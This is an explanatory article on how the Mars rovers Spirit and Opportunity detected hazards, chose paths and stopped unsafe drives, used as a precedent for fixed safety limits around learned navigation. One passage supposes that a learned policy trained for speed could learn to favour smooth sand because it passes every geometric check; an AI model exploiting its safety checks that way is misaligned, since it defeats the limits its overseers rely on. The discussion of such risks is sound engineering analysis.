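# Mars rover fault protection and hazard avoidance as a precedent for fixed safety limits around learned navigation

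## Why a Mars rover must decide for itself, and within what limits

Hazard avoidance is the sensing and software that keep a Mars rover off ground it cannot safely cross. Fault protection is the onboard hardware and software that detect failures and put the rover into a state it can survive until people on Earth respond. Both matter more for a Mars rover than for most robots on Earth, because nobody can watch it while it drives. NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, landed in January 2004 and drove for hours at a time without contact with Earth, under fixed onboard limits that could stop a motion. Engineers documented that record in detail, and it is relevant to the newer problem of keeping a vehicle safe when a neural network, rather than rules written by engineers, chooses where it goes.

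### The delay and the daily command cycle

A radio signal takes from 8 to 42 minutes to travel to Mars and back, depending on the planets' positions in their orbits. *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone, 2007) gives that range and a top driving speed of 124 m an hour for the rovers. Operators on Earth therefore could not steer them by live picture. A rover at full speed would have travelled about 17 m at the shortest delay, and about 87 m at the longest, between taking an image and receiving a stop command based on it. The navigation cameras on the mast measured distances out to only about 20 m, so with a round trip of ten minutes or more, the rover would have passed all the ground measured in the image before the command arrived.

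Driving a rover a few metres at a time, and waiting for a picture after each move, would have occupied a large antenna on Earth for the whole driving period, every day, for each rover. A four-hour period has room for about a dozen such exchanges at a round trip of 20 minutes, the average used in *Surface Navigation and Mobility Intelligence on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, by Maimone, Biesiadecki and colleagues. Many spacecraft share the antennas, which make up NASA's Deep Space Network. Maimone and colleagues list the network's scheduling as a reason why direct remote control was impossible, along with the delay and the hundreds of metres that the scientists wanted to cover. The rovers' software also blocked driving during communication sessions.

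The team therefore normally sent the rover one set of commands per sol, in the morning. (A sol is a Martian day, about 39 minutes longer than a day on Earth; each mission counts sols from landing.) The commands specified which pictures to take, where to place the instruments on the robotic arm, and where to drive. The rover carried them out, usually driving within a four-hour period around local noon, and returned images and data at the end of the sol. It then powered down for the night while people on Earth prepared the next set.

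That preparation filled most of the time available. *Choosing Mars-Time* (Bass, Wales and Shah, 2004) describes a series of ten-hour shifts, one to analyse the returned data and recommend activities and two to turn the recommendations into commands. The data took about 30 minutes to transfer, within a longer window. The whole process took 19 hours at first and about 8 by the start of the extended mission. About 250 people worked on it, and those on the Martian schedule started work 39 minutes later each day.

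Rover drivers, the people who wrote the day's driving commands, therefore worked from a view of the ground that dated from the previous afternoon and learned the outcome of a drive only after it was over. Nagin Cox, an engineer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built and ran the rovers for NASA, called them "remotely sequenced" rather than remotely controlled. Cox (2005), in *The Mars Exploration Rovers*, also describes them as non-deterministic, meaning that the operators would not know where the vehicle was or what surrounded it until the end of the sol. This was a new idea in spacecraft operations at the time.

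Under this arrangement, the two possible errors of a safety check have very unequal consequences. A needless stop at eleven in the morning may lose the rest of the sol's driving, but if a check fails to stop the rover when it should, nobody can step in. As Maimone (2009) put it in *Planetary Rover Systems*, "There is no kill switch", so engineers had to program the rover more conservatively.

NASA JPL still calls real-time remote driving impossible in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Rovers still depend on passing orbiters to relay their data. The relay fleet shrank in June 2026, when NASA gave up on its MAVEN orbiter, which had gone silent.

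### Lunokhod and Sojourner

Remote steering worked on the Moon. The Soviet Union landed Lunokhod 1 there in November 1970 and Lunokhod 2 in January 1973, and the two vehicles covered more than 40 km between them. According to SpaceNews, a five-man team steered Lunokhod 1 by television, with visual delays of up to 20 seconds. Mikhail Malenkov, one of the engineers who developed the chassis, writes in *Self-propelled automatic chassis of Lunokhod-1* that the rover could move between 2.3 and 8.3 m from one command to the next, depending on the driving mode. A careful crew could work with those distances.

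Even so, the designers put automatic safety limits on the crew's driving. An onboard unit stopped the vehicle when its tilt or motor current reached a limit. Other circuits capped continuous driving time and stopped turns at a preset angle. Malenkov explains these caps as a restraint on "possible emotional actions of the driver", and the crew commander could release them. Fixed limits on whoever or whatever chooses the motion are therefore older than autonomous driving on other worlds, and they were first applied to a human driver.

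Lunokhod 2 supplied an argument for keeping such limits on board, since a tilt limit enforced on the vehicle does not depend on the radio. On 11 February 1973, its drivers saw a crater ahead and sent the stop command, but the pictures kept shifting because the rover was still moving. It halted only after they had repeated the command three times. Air & Space's *The Day a Soviet Moon Rover Refused to Stop*, which draws on a declassified technical report, traces the failure to a signal scrambler in the radio system.

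Sojourner, the first rover to operate on Mars, arrived with NASA's Pathfinder lander in July 1997. It weighed 11.5 kg and had a 2 MHz processor. *Sojourner on Mars and Lessons Learned for Future Planetary Rovers* (Wilcox and Nguyen, 1997) describes two main ways of driving it. A "Move" command sent it a set distance with no hazard avoidance, which suited short moves over ground that the operator could see clearly in the lander's images. A "Go to Waypoint" command let the rover's program choose the route. The rover advanced by one wheel radius, stopped, and projected laser stripes onto the ground ahead. Stripes on flat ground appear at known places in the camera image, so the program could calculate the terrain's height from how far a stripe was displaced. It registered a hazard if the height difference between neighbouring points, or between the highest and lowest points, exceeded a threshold.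 It then turned the rover away from the obstacle until it found a gap wide enough to pass.

During every move, Sojourner's software also checked tilt, suspension angles, motor currents and temperatures against limits, and "Go to Waypoint" commands expired after a maximum time. The rover exchanged a signal with the lander after each vehicle length of travel. If the exchange failed, the rover backed up half its length and tried again.

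Sojourner provides only thin evidence for autonomous driving. It drove about 100 m in 83 sols and stayed close to the lander, whose stereo cameras let operators correct the rover's position estimate once per sol. Operators used mostly low-level commands for the first 12 sols. Biesiadecki and colleagues, citing an earlier account by the Sojourner team, note that the mission team greatly underused the rover's autonomy, partly out of caution.

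### What Spirit and Opportunity had to do

The next two rovers had no lander to monitor them and had to meet much more demanding driving requirements. Each had to cover at least 600 m, with a goal of 1000 m, in a planned 90-sol mission. When driving autonomously, they had to average 35 m an hour in terrain about as rocky as the Viking 1 landing site and keep the error in their estimated position within 10% of the distance travelled.

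Each vehicle had six driven wheels, 25 cm across, on a jointed suspension that kept the body fairly level as single wheels climbed over rocks. Pairs of cameras on a mast and low on the front and rear of the body took stereo images, which software could use to compute the shape of the ground. Accelerometers measured tilt. Solar panels supplied enough energy for at most about four hours of driving a day. A single 20 MHz computer ran all the software and often needed two to three minutes to process one stereo pair. Checking the terrain therefore slowed driving considerably, and rover drivers switched the checks off where they judged the ground harmless.

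### Proposing, checking and recovering

Driving a Mars rover safely involves three jobs that are easy to confuse. The first is to propose a motion, such as a half-metre arc to the left. The second is to check the motion, before or while the rover carries it out, and stop it if it breaks a limit. The third is to put the rover in a state where it can wait after a motion has failed or a component has broken.

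In a directed drive on Spirit or Opportunity, a person on Earth fixed the path in advance. In AutoNav mode, an onboard program chose the path to a goal that people had set. Maimone and colleagues sort the rovers' safety checks into command limits, such as a time of day by which driving must end; reactive checks, which halt the rover when tilt, suspension angle or motor current crosses a threshold; and predictive checks, which use stereo images to test the terrain ahead before the rover moves onto it. The reactive checks worked the same way whether a person or a program had chosen the motion.

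The rover's first step in recovering from an error was to stop. Maimone distinguishes goal errors, in which the rover has not reached the planned place but is otherwise fine, from motion errors, in which a quantity such as tilt or motor current has gone out of range. The engineers set the ranges with a margin, so that a rover that had crossed one could still have enough power and a working radio link. Stopping is an option because a rover on firm ground, unlike an aircraft in flight, can usually wait until the next morning.

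Later designers drew the same division more sharply. *A GNC Architecture for Planetary Rovers with Autonomous Navigation Capabilities* (2019) presents a European design in which each job has its own module (GNC stands for guidance, navigation and control). People upload a path, and a hazard detector watches the ground close to the rover and stops it when something is in the way. A local path planner then works out a detour. A separate module for fault detection and recovery monitors slip, orientation and motor current. The American rovers of 2004 separated these jobs less clearly. Their terrain program, GESTALT, built one map of how safe each patch of ground was, and the software used that map both to pick a path and to reject a dangerous one. An error in the map could therefore affect both the proposed path and the predictive check, leaving only the reactive checks.

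### From a scripted planner to a learned one

Together, the checks define a safety envelope, which is the set of states and actions they allow regardless of what the planner proposes. For Spirit and Opportunity, much of this envelope consisted of numerical limits set well inside what the vehicle could physically do. The suspension could in theory climb a rock 35 cm tall, but the body cleared flat ground by only 29 cm. Engineers set the normal obstacle limit at 20 cm, which left room for tilt and for errors in the stereo measurements. People on Earth could adjust these limits for different terrain.

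The planner inside this envelope was scripted, meaning that engineers wrote its rules and could work out which path it would take for a given map and goal. A learned navigation policy is a program, usually a neural network, that chooses motions by a rule obtained from training data or from trial and error. Engineers do not write this rule, and often no one can state it. Does a fixed check that bounded a scripted planner also bound a learned one?

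Fixed safety limits can arguably work around learned navigation too, because a tilt check compares an accelerometer reading with a set number, regardless of what issued the command. The reactive checks had already worked on the same principle with both rover drivers and AutoNav, which choose commands very differently.

There are two reasons to doubt that the rover precedent fully carries over to learned navigation. First, stereo images show the shape of the ground but not whether it will bear a wheel, and Maimone and colleagues state that the design left hazards of that kind to people on Earth. Rover drivers covered part of the gap by choosing where to send the vehicle. A policy trained to make fast progress, with the checks as its only penalty, could learn to favour smooth sand, because smooth sand passes every geometric test. Second, Cox reports that engineers developed the rovers' fault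 protection after they had designed the core autonomy, so they knew what kind of behaviour they had to contain. With a learned policy, each round of retraining may change that behaviour after the limits are in place.

*Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) adds a learned classifier to ENav, the path-planning software of NASA's Perseverance rover. The classifier helps rank candidate paths, and a fixed check called ACE still tests them for safety. *MLNav* (2022) presents the same arrangement as a general design principle for safety-critical robots, with a learned component guiding the search and a model-based collision checker making the final check on the chosen path. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) uses learning in the safety check itself. It gives ENav an additional map of learned hazard values and raises a fault when the rover tries to enter a cell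 whose average value exceeds a fixed maximum.

All three concern learned components that run alongside onboard navigation software. For the AI-planned drives that Perseverance made in December 2025, by contrast, Anthropic's model Claude wrote the commands on Earth. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that engineers simulated and adjusted the commands before sending them. None of this work bases its argument on how the checks on Spirit and Opportunity performed over years on Mars. Extending that operating record to learned policies in general is an inference from the engineering evidence, and it depends on how much of the rovers' safety came from the checks rather than from the planner's predictability or the rover drivers' caution.

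## How Spirit and Opportunity detected hazards and chose a path

In AutoNav mode, a program called GESTALT (Grid-based Estimation of Surface Traversability Applied to Local Terrain) rated the ground around the rover and picked the next move. JPL engineers based it on Morphin, an earlier obstacle-avoidance method from Carnegie Mellon University. The rover took a pair of images while standing still, and GESTALT turned them into a map of the nearby ground, compared several dozen possible paths with the map and chose one. The rover then drove about half a metre along that path, stopped and repeated the process. It took no terrain images while driving, and only the reactive checks could halt the wheels during that time.

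*Stereo Vision and Rover Navigation Software for Planetary Exploration* (Goldberg, Maimone and Matthies, 2002) described the program two years before the landings and listed default values for most of its parameters. The team later changed some settings, so the 2002 defaults show how the parts fitted together but may not be the values the rovers used on Mars.

### From two images to points on the ground

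Two cameras mounted side by side record the same rock at slightly different positions in their images, and the shift is larger for nearer rocks. If the cameras are a distance B apart and have a focal length of f pixels, a shift of d pixels puts the rock at a distance of

Z = f × B / d

The navigation cameras on the mast, or Navcams, sat 20 cm apart. At the image size that AutoNav used, their 45-degree view corresponds to a focal length of roughly 310 pixels, so a rock 4 m away shifts by about 15 pixels between the two cameras' images and a rock 20 m away by only 3. An error of one pixel would misplace the nearer rock by about 30 cm and the farther one by 5 m or more. The software measured shifts to a fraction of a pixel, so its actual errors were smaller, but their growth with distance helps to explain why onboard terrain analysis covered only the few metres nearest the rover.

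The cameras could take images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, but reading one out took about five seconds, so the camera electronics merged the rows in groups of four and software averaged the result down to 256 by 256. According to Goldberg and colleagues, each halving of an image's width and height cuts the computation by a factor of eight and makes the distance estimates half as precise. The two halvings therefore cut the computation by a factor of 64 and made the estimates a quarter as precise.

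The program first aligned the two images, so that a feature in one lay on the same row in the other, and filtered out differences in overall brightness. It then slid a small window (7 by 7 pixels in the 2002 version) along the row to find the best match. Several filters removed doubtful results. One dropped a match if the neighbouring positions fitted about equally well. Another repeated the search from the right image to the left and dropped any pixel where the two searches disagreed. A third deleted small isolated patches of data. On ground with no visible texture, these filters tend to leave a gap in the data instead of a wrong distance.

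The rovers converted the surviving matches into 3D points. Spirit obtained about 15,000 points from an average image pair, whereas Sojourner's laser stripes had yielded at most 20. The matching took 24 to 30 seconds per pair on the rovers' computer, according to Maimone, Johnson and colleagues in *Autonomous Navigation Results from the Mars Exploration Rover (MER) Mission*.

### Rating a patch of ground

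GESTALT sorted the points into a grid of square cells 20 cm wide, about the size of a wheel. The grid covered 10 m by 10 m on Spirit and 12 m by 12 m on Opportunity. It moved with the rover and kept rocks that had left the cameras' view. The rover placed these rocks by counting wheel turns, so wheel slip could shift the map relative to the ground. When the rover also ran visual odometry, it measured its actual movement by tracking terrain features between images.

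In the 2002 design, each cell stored only ten numbers, however many points fell into it: the number of points, the sums of their x, y and z coordinates, and the sums of the squares and pairwise products of those coordinates. These are enough to fit a plane by least squares, and adding the numbers for several cells gives the numbers for the larger patch they form. A slow processor could therefore fit a separate plane around every cell in the map.

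The patch was a disc 2.6 m across, centred on the cell and wide enough to contain the whole rover, including its solar panels, whichever way it faced. The disc covered an area of about 130 cells. A cell's score therefore described how safe the rover would be with its centre there, so the rest of the program could treat the rover as a single point on the map. This effectively enlarged obstacles, since a rock 30 cm wide could give every cell within 1.3 m of it a poor score.

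The program applied three tests to each disc. Biesiadecki and colleagues give typical limits for them:

- Tilt, the angle between the fitted plane and the horizontal, had a limit of 20 degrees.
- Roughness, a measure of how far the points scatter about the plane, had a limit of 7 cm.
- Step height, the largest difference in height between cells in the disc after a correction for tilt, had a limit of 20 cm.

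The rover scaled each result linearly to a number from 0 to 255 and used the lowest of the three as the cell's "goodness".

Take a cell whose disc tilts by 8 degrees, with a roughness of 2 cm and a largest step of 12 cm. Assume, for illustration, that each scale runs in a straight line from 255 on perfectly flat ground to 0 at the limit. The three scores are then

- tilt: 255 × (1 − 8/20) = 153
- roughness: 255 × (1 − 2/7) ≈ 182
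- step: 255 × (1 − 12/20) = 102

and the cell's goodness is 102. An average would have given 146 and let the smooth surface make up for the step. With the lowest score, a 20 cm step brings the cell to zero however level and smooth the rest of the disc is. The real scale was a little more lenient at the harmless end, at least in 2002, when the program ignored steps lower than a third of the rover's ground clearance.

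### Choosing an arc

In the first months on Mars, the program compared 23 forward arcs of different curvature, 23 backward arcs and two turns on the spot. Biesiadecki and colleagues later described a normal set of 96 paths, some of which were a turn on the spot followed by a straight line. The program laid each path over the map and added up the goodness of the cells it crossed, giving more weight to nearer cells. The 2002 defaults limited this sum to the first 3 m.

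A weighted sum alone is a poor safety check, because good cells can offset a bad one. Three invented paths illustrate this. Each crosses five cells, weighted 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 from near to far.

| Path | Cell scores, near to far | Weighted average | Lowest cell | With a minimum score for every cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 240, 240, 240, 0, 240 | 208 | 0 | Rejected |
| Slight left | 150, 150, 150, 150, 150 | 150 | 150 | Chosen |
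| Sharp right | 200, 180, 60, 60, 200 | 148 | 60 | Allowed |

If the program used only the average, it would send the rover straight ahead, across a cell it had marked as impassable. GESTALT prevented this with a hard veto on each cell, which removed such paths before the comparison started. The parameter list in Goldberg and colleagues includes a minimum goodness, 10 by default, that every cell on a path must exceed. On the illustrative scale above, a cell falls to that level at a step of about 19 cm.

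Swelling obstacles gave some protection even without the veto, since a path aimed at the middle of a rock would cross a long run of zeros and score badly. The veto mattered most for paths that clipped the edge of a swollen obstacle, where one or two zeros could have little effect on the sum. Averaging still hid differences between paths that stayed above the minimum. The last two paths in the table score almost the same, although one crosses ground with steps of about 15 cm.

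The rules for unmeasured ground were more permissive. In the 2002 defaults, a cell with no data had a goodness of 11, one point above the minimum. Unmeasured ground therefore made a path unattractive but did not rule it out, so the veto covered only measured hazards. Some allowance like this is hard to avoid, because a rover that has just turned, or that has to back away from a rock, often faces ground outside its map.

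After scoring each path for safety, the program gave it a second score for how well it led towards the waypoint, the target position set from Earth. The direct path scored highest, and scores fell along a bell-shaped curve for paths on either side. A similar curve gave higher scores to paths close to the current steering direction. If the waypoint lay inside the rover's tightest turning circle, which had a radius of 1 m, the program favoured backing away first and then approaching along a forward arc.

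The design also departs from a plain sum in how it combines safety and progress. In the 2002 version, the program took a weighted average of the two scores only when both were above a threshold, 26 by default. If either was lower, the lower one became the path's final score. A path with a safety score of 20 therefore got a final score of 20 even if it pointed straight at the waypoint, so a high progress score could not make up for dangerous ground.

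The rover then took the best path if its score met a minimum. If no forward path did, the rover took images in the opposite direction and rated those paths too. If none of them met the minimum either, the rover did not move and the drive ended. *The Mars Exploration Rover Surface Mobility Flight Software* (Biesiadecki and Maimone, 2006) classes this outcome as a goal error, which leaves the rover safe. People on Earth then chose another route for the next sol.

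Rover drivers could also choose an arc themselves and use the terrain map only as a veto. In these "guarded" moves, the software allowed or refused the arc without looking for an alternative. On sol 147, such a check stopped Spirit from driving into a rock.

### Opportunity's fine soil

The design relied on cameras picking out texture in the ground, which they could not always do at Opportunity's landing site. The engineers had planned to use the hazard cameras, or Hazcams, which sat about half a metre above the ground on the front and rear of the body. Their view of about 125 degrees covered more than the rover's full width a short distance ahead, which is necessary for steering around obstacles. Spirit, on rocky ground, used the Hazcams for all its onboard terrain analysis.

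Opportunity landed on Meridiani Planum, a plain with very fine soil and almost no rocks. With a 125-degree view spread across 256 pixels, each pixel covers about 3.4 cm at a distance of 4 m, far more than a grain of this soil. The surface therefore appeared an even grey, and the stereo program had nothing to match. A Navcam pixel covers only about 1.2 cm at the same distance, which proved to be enough, so the team reconfigured Opportunity to map the terrain with its mast cameras.

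The narrower view of one Navcam pair covered just enough ground to check a single path several metres ahead, according to early results from Maimone and colleagues. Opportunity could detect a hazard in front of it and stop, but it had less information for finding a way around. This was acceptable on a plain with so few obstacles, and the team later added the ability to combine more than one pair of mast images. Biesiadecki and colleagues point out that the smooth images were mildly reassuring, since ground without large visible features also has no large steps. The ground could still be soft, and GESTALT had no test for that.

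Maimone and colleagues acknowledge that before landing, the team had tested autonomous navigation almost entirely with the fixed Hazcams. Opportunity therefore drove autonomously in a configuration that had seen little use on Earth. The switch worked because GESTALT required only a set of measured points, regardless of which camera supplied them.

### Mounds and the April 2004 update

Spirit's first autonomous drives showed that the program was too cautious. It would not drive the rover over gentle mounds, which Maimone and colleagues compare to the pitcher's mound on a baseball field. The cause was the step test, which in the software first used on Mars checked for height differences of 20 cm anywhere within the 2.6 m disc. The test treated a rounded mound that rises 20 cm from the edge of the disc to its centre like a vertical rock face of the same height, which is a real obstacle. The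 mound's average slope is only about 9 degrees, less than half the tilt limit. The tilt correction did not help, because a plane fitted to a symmetrical mound is level.

*Mars Exploration Rover Surface Operations* (Leger, Trebi-Ollennu and colleagues) reports that field tests had revealed the oversensitivity before landing and that the team had written a fix. The team kept the older software for the three-month primary mission because the fault shortened drives but did not endanger the rover. The terrain between the lander and Spirit's first destination, the rim of Bonneville Crater, turned out to be mostly level, so the decision had little effect.

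Both rovers received the corrected software in early April 2004. It no longer treated a change of slope as an obstacle, and the later step test used a smaller disc based on the footprint of the six wheels. Before the update, the rovers lost a lot of time because they had to process new images after every autonomous move. They could now skip this for several steps if the existing map showed that all the paths ahead were safe. In very easy terrain, AutoNav then reached 35 m an hour, the average speed the mission had originally required.

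Spirit had driven 617 m by sol 89, just before the update. Over the following 65 sols its total rose to 3.2 km, with 1.1 km of autonomous driving. The software was one reason, but Spirit was also now crossing an open plain towards distant hills and stopping less often to examine rocks, and its drivers had gained experience.

Some excess caution remained even after the update, because the program still described the rover as a disc for the other tests. A real rover is longer than it is wide, and can straddle a low rock or pass close beside a high one. Maimone and colleagues write that people on Earth could very often drive the vehicle safely through areas that the onboard program declared unsafe. This was a particular nuisance near scientific targets, which tended to be rocks or to have rocks around them. (Perseverance's later check estimates the clearance under the actual wheels and body.)

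### The driving record and sol 109

Biesiadecki and colleagues report that by May 2005 the two rovers had driven more than 2,700 m with autonomous hazard avoidance, and that the software had kept both safe throughout. Maimone and colleagues report "over 2500 meters" for the first 21 months. The two figures probably count different things. In Maimone and colleagues' breakdown, which runs to mid-August 2005, AutoNav accounts for about 2,580 m, and guarded moves bring the total to about 2,730 m.

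Spirit's longest autonomous stretch up to mid-2005 was 79 m, on sol 133. Opportunity drove 284 m autonomously over three sols in early 2005, after driving 106 m on a path its drivers had fixed in advance.

Driving 2.7 km without an accident is encouraging, but the sample is small. If accidents happened at random at a constant rate of one every 900 m, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none over this distance. The rover drivers also usually placed waypoints to keep the vehicle away from the worst areas, even in AutoNav mode, so much of the record reflects both human route choice and onboard checking.

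Spirit's drive on sol 109 shows the difference between a path set by drivers and one chosen by AutoNav more clearly than most. The rover stood on the rim of Missoula Crater, and its drivers could see the ground only as far as a local horizon about 50 m away. They commanded a fixed path to that horizon and used AutoNav for the slope beyond it, which no image from the ground had shown. Orbital pictures could not resolve a 20 cm rock, so they were no help with individual hazards. Leger and colleagues recall "a nerve-wracking wait" for the pictures from the end of the drive, which showed wheel tracks curving around several large rocks on a slope of 9 or 10 degrees.

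The rocks on that slope were the kind of hazard the program could measure, and a person could not have planned a route around them in advance. The drive is good evidence that the geometric check worked without human help on the terrain it was designed for. But it was a single drive, and the engineers had already watched AutoNav work for several months before risking it.

### Dead ends and Field D*

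GESTALT mapped terrain only out to 5 or 6 m from the rover and planned one step at a time. This was enough to go around a boulder. But if a row of rocks or the edge of a depression curved around the rover like a horseshoe, the preference for paths towards the waypoint kept steering it back into the closed end. In a directed drive, a person on Earth prevented this by planning the whole route. A rover driving autonomously could shuffle back and forth in the dead end until it reached a time limit or a separate check detected that it was making no progress. Neither outcome put the rover in danger, but both could use up the rest of the sol's driving time.

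In mid-2006 the team uploaded new software with a route planner called Field D*. Planners of this type divide a larger area into a grid and give each part a difficulty score, which is low for easy ground and very high for an obstacle. They work outwards from the goal to calculate the lowest total score for reaching it from each grid point. When the rover discovers a new obstacle, the planner updates only the totals that the obstacle affects, which saves computation. Inside a dead end, the totals rise as the map fills in, until the route with the lowest total leads back out.

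Simple grid planners let a path run only from one grid point to the next, which produces zigzags in steps of 45 degrees. Field D* produces straighter, shorter routes by letting the path cross the edge of a cell at any point. It estimates the remaining cost at that point by interpolation. If the two ends of an edge have remaining costs of g₁ and g₂, a point a fraction t of the way from the first end to the second has a remaining cost of about (1 − t) × g₁ + t × g₂. For example, if the costs at the two ends are 10 and 14, the estimate a quarter of the way from the first end is 11.

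Field D* let the rovers backtrack sensibly but did not expand the range of hazards they could detect. Biesiadecki and colleagues note that path planning can only be as good as the obstacle detection it relies on.

### What was fixed, and in what sense engineers could verify it

The safety limits around AutoNav were fixed in the sense that the program could not change them. It did not learn from its drives, and it could not raise its obstacle limit from 20 to 25 cm, for example, because of something it encountered on the way to a waypoint. People could change nearly everything, including the obstacle height, the maximum tilt, the size of the grid and which tests to run, so the protection on a given sol depended on that sol's settings. Tech Briefs' *Software for Analyzing Traversability of Terrain*, a short NASA notice about the program, says users can reset the navigation parameters at any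 time.

Rover drivers could respond to a new kind of terrain within days by writing different commands. Changing the procedure itself meant changing the onboard software, which took between several months and a year to develop, test, validate and transmit to Mars. This work included regression testing, in which engineers run a new version on old cases to check that it has not broken anything that used to work.

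Engineers could check GESTALT's behaviour partly because every score had a traceable cause. If the program rejected an arc, an engineer could find the cell responsible, see which of the three tests had produced its score and compare the measured step or tilt with the original images. The program produced diagnostic pictures for this purpose, showing the height map, the obstacles and the ranking of possible headings.

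Second, people could run the same assessment on Earth. Spirit's drivers applied the rover's own hazard software to images it had sent back and used the resulting obstacle maps in their planning. They could predict how the software would rate ground they had already seen. But the path of an autonomous drive over unseen ground also depended on terrain nobody had yet measured. The drivers could not predict where such a drive would end, so they did not add a final unchecked move to it.

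Third, the team drove prototypes over real obstacles. Goldberg and colleagues describe a successful 5 m run through a narrow obstacle course and another of 17.5 m in JPL's outdoor test yard, over terrain modelled on the Viking 2 landing site. They measured the rover's true path with a surveyor's instrument and compared it with the path the software recorded. Other runs went less well because errors in the estimated position corrupted the map.

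None of this is a formal proof of safety. One could perhaps prove a limited property of the code, such as that it never selects an arc across a cell whose recorded goodness is below the minimum. Such a proof would not cover the step from camera images to recorded heights, which depends on light, texture and camera calibration. Confidence in that step came from trials, which did not fully reflect the soil Opportunity encountered.

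Testing also missed some ordinary bugs. On sol 120, as Spirit approached a waypoint near the rim of Lahontan Crater, it drove back and forth in short arcs without settling on its target. Leger and colleagues trace this to an error in how the flight software handled the height difference between the waypoint and the origin of the rover's local coordinates. They report no damage from the error, which affected how the rover pursued its goal.

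## Who could stop a drive: limits set from Earth and limits enforced on board

Nobody on Earth could stop Spirit or Opportunity once a drive had begun. A rover could stop early only if the flight software already contained a check for the condition or the drivers had written one into that morning's commands. One such check was GESTALT's, which blocked moves onto dangerous ground. Up to August 2005, the drivers used it for only about a quarter of the distance the rovers covered, and otherwise relied on simpler limits and their own reading of the images.

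### Three layers of limits

Of the three layers of safety checks, the command limits had the least to do with terrain. Each command to drive to a waypoint had a timeout, and a separate limit set the time of day by which all driving had to end. On Spirit, Leger and colleagues explain, this left enough time to take pictures before the afternoon's communication session. Without those pictures, the drivers would have had little to plan the next sol's drive from. Other command limits, called activity constraints, kept the rover from doing two incompatible things at once. At every step, the software confirmed that the robotic arm was stowed, no communication session was in progress and no earlier error was outstanding.

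These rules could take up much of a sol. Soon after landing, a heater on Opportunity's arm stuck on and ran through the night, which left the arm's joints too warm to use until about 11:30 in the morning. The rover had to stow the arm before driving, and in its first two months it used the arm on almost every sol. It therefore started driving hours later than Spirit, according to *Driving Opportunity at Meridiani Planum* (Biesiadecki, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2005).

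Most of the reactive checks ran eight times a second, so at its normal speed of 3.75 cm per second the rover moved about half a centimetre between checks. The software calculated forward pitch, sideways roll and overall tilt from the accelerometers and compared each with its own limit. It stopped the rover only if a value stayed over its limit for a set number of checks, presumably so that a single jolt would not end a drive. Sensors on the suspension measured three more angles, each with a permitted range. The software detected stalled wheels by checking motor current against a limit.

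One optional tilt check was for energy rather than stability. Both rovers were south of the Martian equator and had solar panels fixed flat on top of the body, so they collected more energy when they leaned north. Drivers could set a minimum northward tilt, and the rover stopped if it leaned north by less than that.

Reactive checks added almost no driving time, but they responded only after something had started to go wrong. At that point, according to Maimone and colleagues, they could stop the vehicle safely. The predictive checks, which GESTALT supplied, could reject a motion before the wheels turned, but image processing made them slow. The reactive checks on tilt, suspension and motors were therefore available in every driving mode, while the predictive ones ran only when the drivers asked for them.

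The boundaries between the layers were not sharp. One check counted how many steps the rover had taken since it last moved a set distance, and stopped it if it was making too little progress. Biesiadecki and colleagues list this among the reactive checks, and Maimone and colleagues list it among the command limits. The kind of error the stop produced mattered more for the rover than which layer the check belonged to.

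### Goal errors and motion errors

A goal error left the rover safe but short of its objective. After a motion error, the software blocked all further motion until people on Earth had analysed what happened.

Biesiadecki and Maimone give the full list of goal errors and motion errors. Goal errors include reaching the time-of-day limit, running out of time on the way to a waypoint, finding no safe path and making too little progress. Motion errors include excessive tilt, an excessive suspension angle, a motor fault, a failure to obtain images and an arm that comes loose during a drive.

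The software classified errors cautiously. It treated an unknown tilt as an excessive one, so a rover that lost its tilt measurement stopped. It also classed a failure to reach a waypoint in time as a goal error, and a failure to finish a single step towards it in time as a motion error. This distinction makes sense because a detour around rocks can easily delay a rover by an hour, whereas a half-metre step takes about 13 seconds at normal speed. If a step overruns, something may be wrong with the wheels or motors.

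Whether a goal error was safe also depended on where people had sent the rover. On sol 156, Spirit was trying to reach a waypoint on a slope. Slippage had turned it off its heading, and its tightest turn could not correct the error. It repeatedly reversed direction, sliding further downhill each time, until the drive ended in a fault. Leger and colleagues report that the rover was never in danger, because the planned path stayed clear of obstacles. If there had been a boulder below the waypoint, the rover could have slid into it.

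### How the drivers divided the distance

For each part of a drive, the drivers decided who would choose each arc, whether the rover would check the ground ahead, and whether it would use visual odometry to measure its actual movement. The table gives the distance driven under each combination of these choices up to 15 August 2005 (sol 573 for Spirit and sol 555 for Opportunity). The rovers measured these distances themselves, and wheel slip could inflate them.

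| Driving mode | Who chose each arc | Ground checked ahead | Spirit | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | Rover drivers | No | 451 m | 1,973 m |
| Directed, with visual odometry | Rover drivers | No | 410 m | 561 m |
| Blind waypoint | Onboard program | No | 2,196 m | 1,911 m |
| Blind waypoint, with visual odometry | Onboard program | No | 379 m | 121 m |
| Guarded | Rover drivers | Yes | 36 m | 117 m |
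| AutoNav | Onboard program | Yes | 1,315 m | 1,262 m |
| AutoNav, with visual odometry | Onboard program | Yes | 3 m | 0 m |

AutoNav accounted for 27% of Spirit's distance and 21% of Opportunity's. Spirit's most common mode, at 46%, was the blind waypoint drive, in which the onboard program chose arcs to correct the rover's heading toward a waypoint. It did this without sensing the terrain, so the drivers had to make sure beforehand that the route was clear.

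Altogether, the rovers covered about 8 km of their 10.7 km without any predictive check. Their good record over that distance largely reflects the drivers' judgement and the firmness of the plains, and is little evidence of how well GESTALT worked. But distance is a poor measure of each layer's contribution to safety, because the drivers tended to use AutoNav where they could not see the ground well. Its quarter of the distance probably included much of the terrain where an onboard check was most useful.

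### What the checks cost in time

A rover could cover 124 m an hour on a directed drive. With AutoNav, it covered 36 m an hour on easy ground and about 10 m among obstacles. Visual odometry alone also limited it to about 10 m an hour, because the rover had to take a new pair of images roughly every 60 cm. Using AutoNav and visual odometry together reduced the speed to 6 m an hour. This combination gave the rover the most information about its surroundings and movement, but the two rovers drove a total of only 3 m this way in 19 months.

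Biesiadecki and colleagues work through an example of a 70 m drive across a plain. Heat and energy usually limited driving to between 1.5 and 2 hours a sol.

| Way of covering 70 m | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 50 m directed, then 20 m with AutoNav | about 1 hour 25 minutes |
| AutoNav throughout | 2 to 7 hours |
| AutoNav and visual odometry throughout | up to 12 hours |

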